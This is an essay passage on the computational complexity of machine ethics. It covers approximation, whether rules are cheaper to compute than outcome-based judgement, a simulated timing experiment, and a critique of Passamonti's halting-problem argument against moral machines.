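A result from October 2026 makes some of the hard problems look less difficult. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reported that OpenAI had published an algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem in logic, whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially. This refuted the *exponential time hypothesis*, which many researchers had relied on, and the Lean proof checker confirmed the refutation. The algorithm still takes more than polynomial time, so P versus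 NP remains open.

For an input of size *n* = 100, a procedure that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰ of them, while one that takes 2 to the power √*n* needs 1,024. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* describes the number of steps needed to solve intractable problems as growing exponentially or faster, which is now too pessimistic for some of these problems.

A good approximation may also be enough for practical purposes such as planning deliveries. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* illustrates this with the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden, an example of an NP-hard problem. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route 855,597 units long. By June, researchers had shown that no route could be shorter than 855,528, so Helsgaun's was at most 69 units too long, or less than 0.01%. Proving that it was the shortest took until May 2004 and the equivalent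 of about 85 years of computing on one processor.

The article recommends that systems report how far their answer might be from the best one. This would suit the care robot, because a hospital could then decide whether the possible shortfall mattered.

Approximation even helps with the endless future that makes planning undecidable. Suppose each step earns a reward between −10 and 0, and the designer uses a discount factor of 0.9. Everything after the hundredth step then changes the total by less than 0.003. A robot that finds the best plan for only the first 100 steps therefore comes within 0.003 of the best possible total. The 100-step problem is decidable, though solving it may still be slow.

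Stenseke anticipates this reply and objects that somebody must then justify how close is close enough, which may differ from case to case. That is true, but outcome-based designers already have to choose such numbers, including *w*, the penalty for overriding a patient's refusal. A more serious difficulty is that some problems, including the kindergarten problem, are as hard to approximate as to solve. For Bayesian networks, a fast approximation exists if no probability in the network is close to 0. That condition is a problem for ethics because rare disasters are among the things a careful agent most needs to consider.

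No procedure can guarantee the best action, or even a nearly best one, in every situation a machine could conceivably meet. A machine could still act well in every situation its designers built it for.

### Whether the results favour rules

Studies disagree about whether applying rules takes less computation than judging outcomes. A program that has stored the rule "in situation X, do Y" needs one step to apply it, so rules seem to take much less. Lindner and colleagues supported this in 2020, finding that checking a plan of action against duties takes time proportional to the plan's size, while checking it against utilitarianism is PSPACE-complete. But Reynolds had found in 2005 that both approaches take exponential time in the worst case. Stenseke and Balkenius, in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, treat these conflicting results as a sign of how poorly researchers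 understand the subject.

A stored rule is also fast only if somebody has done the work beforehand. A separate rule for every combination of 40 yes-or-no facts would mean storing about a trillion rules. A general rule such as "do not harm others" takes far less storage, but the robot has to predict harm to follow it, which brings back the problem of the Bayesian network.

Suppose an agent applies the Golden Rule, "treat others as you would like others to treat you", by checking ten actions against its own 20 preferences. That takes 200 comparisons, but the agent may treat people in ways that only it would like. If it instead checks the actions against the 20 preferences of each of 50 other people, it needs 10,000 comparisons, which is still trivial for a computer, but finding out what those people prefer is hard.

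Rules are commonly thought to be computationally simpler, but Stenseke concludes that the question has no straightforward answer and that the common view is often false. The results give designers a reason to use rules in some large problems, but they do little to explain the choices designers made, because neither approach is slow at the size of most existing projects. Winfield's outcome-based robot kept up with events in real time, and the care robot compares two options with a few multiplications.

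### Timing three algorithms

Stenseke and Balkenius ran three algorithms in the same simulated setting and counted the computational steps each used to make 300 decisions. The setting contained ten situations, each with several possible actions. Every action had a fixed value, a whole number chosen at random between −40 and +40, which the algorithms could learn only by trying the action.

Suppose one situation offers three actions worth −12, 5 and 31, in that order. The algorithms would behave as follows:

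| Algorithm | Method | What it settles on |
|---|---|---|
| ConsExplore | Tries every action, then compares all the recorded values each time | 31 |
| ConsExploit | Tries actions until one has a positive value, then repeats it | 5 |
| ConsExploreDeo | Tries every action, then stores the best as a rule for that situation | 31 |

ConsExplore, ConsExploit and ConsExploreDeo all levelled off after about 100 decisions. ConsExplore reached the best possible values but was slow. ConsExploit was much faster but reached only satisfactory values. ConsExploreDeo reached the same values as ConsExplore using a twentieth of the resources.

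Stenseke and Balkenius present this as evidence that rules make outcome-based decisions more efficient. The gain in efficiency is real, but it comes more from memory than from anything specific to ethics. ConsExplore goes through the same list at every decision although nothing has changed, and an outcome-based program that remembered its last answer would be just as fast. None of the three algorithms starts with a duty that somebody wrote down, as most rule-based systems do, so the experiment does not compare outcomes with that kind of rule.

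Keeping the values fixed also gives the stored rule an advantage. If the best action in a situation became harmful halfway through, ConsExploreDeo would keep performing it, while ConsExplore could detect the change if it updated its records.

Stenseke and Balkenius acknowledge that real environments are far more complex. They expect a self-driving car's ethical decisions to take few resources compared with its training and sensors.

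### Passamonti's argument from the halting problem

Slow answers are one worry, and Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can’t Be Moral*, raises another, which is that a machine might never answer at all. The essay concerns machines that infer their moral principles from data. Its argument rests on Turing's proof that the halting problem is undecidable, which runs as follows:

1. Suppose there were a program H that could tell, for any program and any input, whether the program would eventually stop.
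2. Somebody could then write a program D that reads the text of another program and asks H whether that program would stop if it were given its own text.
3. If H answers "yes", D runs forever. If H answers "no", D stops.
4. Now give D its own text. If H predicts that D will stop, D runs forever, and if H predicts that D will run forever, D stops.
5. H is wrong in either case, so no such program exists.

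Passamonti applies this to ethics in six steps:

1. A moral agent must be able to make a new decision in every situation, within the time available. An agent that merely lets its earlier plan continue because it failed to decide is not acting morally.
2. To decide, a machine must answer a "constrained algorithmic moral question": does a possible action have a certain moral property, such as being permissible, and is it consistent with all the machine's earlier moral commitments?
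3. The machine is equivalent to a Turing machine, so the halting problem applies to it.
4. Therefore no "Moral Checking Machine" can determine with certainty whether the agent will answer the question or calculate forever.
5. People cannot settle this by inspection either, because a moral outlook inferred from data is inscrutable.
6. Nobody can guarantee that the agent will always decide, so it is not a moral agent.

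The essay's example is a military drone with three commitments: destroy military targets, minimise collateral damage and respect international law. It has locked its course onto an airbase when a group of civilians appears beside the target. If the drone's calculation never ends, it will strike the base without having reached a decision.

The danger in the example is real, but the theorem does not establish it. The theorem shows that no single checker can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. Programmers still routinely prove that particular programs stop. For instance, a program that checks 30 moves one after another and then picks the best will stop as long as each check does.

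The fifth step is the weakest. An ordinary trained network performs a fixed number of multiplications for each input and then stops, though nobody may know why it gives the verdict it does. A chatbot produces its answer piece by piece and could in principle go on for a very long time, but developers can limit the length. It is therefore often easier to be sure that a learned system will stop than that a program searching for a proof will.

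The essay also doesn't show that the drone's own question is undecidable. If the drone writes its three commitments and the new action in simple logic, it can test whether they are consistent by trying every combination of true and false. That might be slow with many statements, but it always ends. Undecidability arises in richer logics that can make general statements about unlimited collections of things, and the drone's question involves only a limited number of aircraft and civilians.

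Rice's theorem, which concerns program behaviour in general, fits Passamonti's worry about inscrutable machines better. It implies that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether its answers have a given property, such as never recommending that anyone override a competent refusal. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) notes that people nevertheless understood how most well-designed programs worked, whereas with neural networks they can mostly only look at the inputs and outputs. The uncertainty about a trained drone is therefore more about which decision it will reach than about whether it will reach one.

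### Time limits and human deciders

A designer can make sure that a program always answers, even if its calculation would never finish, by adding a timer and a default answer. The drone could abort the strike if it had no verdict after two seconds. In Passamonti's example, the civilians are in danger because the designer made "continue" the default.

Passamonti could reply that a timer does not decide anything, since the drone has not evaluated the new information. But the default can depend on that information. For example, the drone might abort if it detects people near the target and continue otherwise. Soldiers follow such rules when they hold fire in doubtful cases, and few people would say they had stopped acting morally.

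The answer the timer forces may be wrong. Choosing the default is also a moral decision, which the designer makes in advance.

Passamonti's comparison with people is also weak. Passamonti states without evidence that a human operator would always decide on a new action, even if only to continue with the current one. But people freeze in emergencies, and nobody can guarantee with absolute certainty that an operator will not. If human thought is a form of computation, as Seo and Thorson assume, the halting problem applies to people too. Otherwise, Passamonti needs an argument that people can do something no program can, which the essay does not offer.

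Passamonti concedes that the argument doesn't make all of the drone's decisions incomputable, and claims only that nobody can know in advance whether the drone will reach a decision. The essay also leaves open how far the problem affects machines that follow rules written by their designers. The argument therefore supports testing a machine and giving it a safe default, but not the claim that machines cannot be moral.

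Intractable problems are just as hard for people. Nobody considers a million combinations of actions before helping a patient, and Camerer and colleagues estimated from many experimental games that players reason on average only about 1.5 levels deep about what others will do. People manage with habits, short plans and a good sense of which options to ignore. An experienced nurse considers perhaps three responses to a patient's refusal, and the best one is probably among them.

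A machine can use similar shortcuts, but its designer or its training has to supply them. Stenseke suggests that philosophers could also use this kind of analysis to determine which problems a follower of a moral theory can reasonably be expected to solve. On that view, it would be unreasonable for a theory to require either a nurse or a robot to find the best of 6.6 × 10¹⁸ plans.
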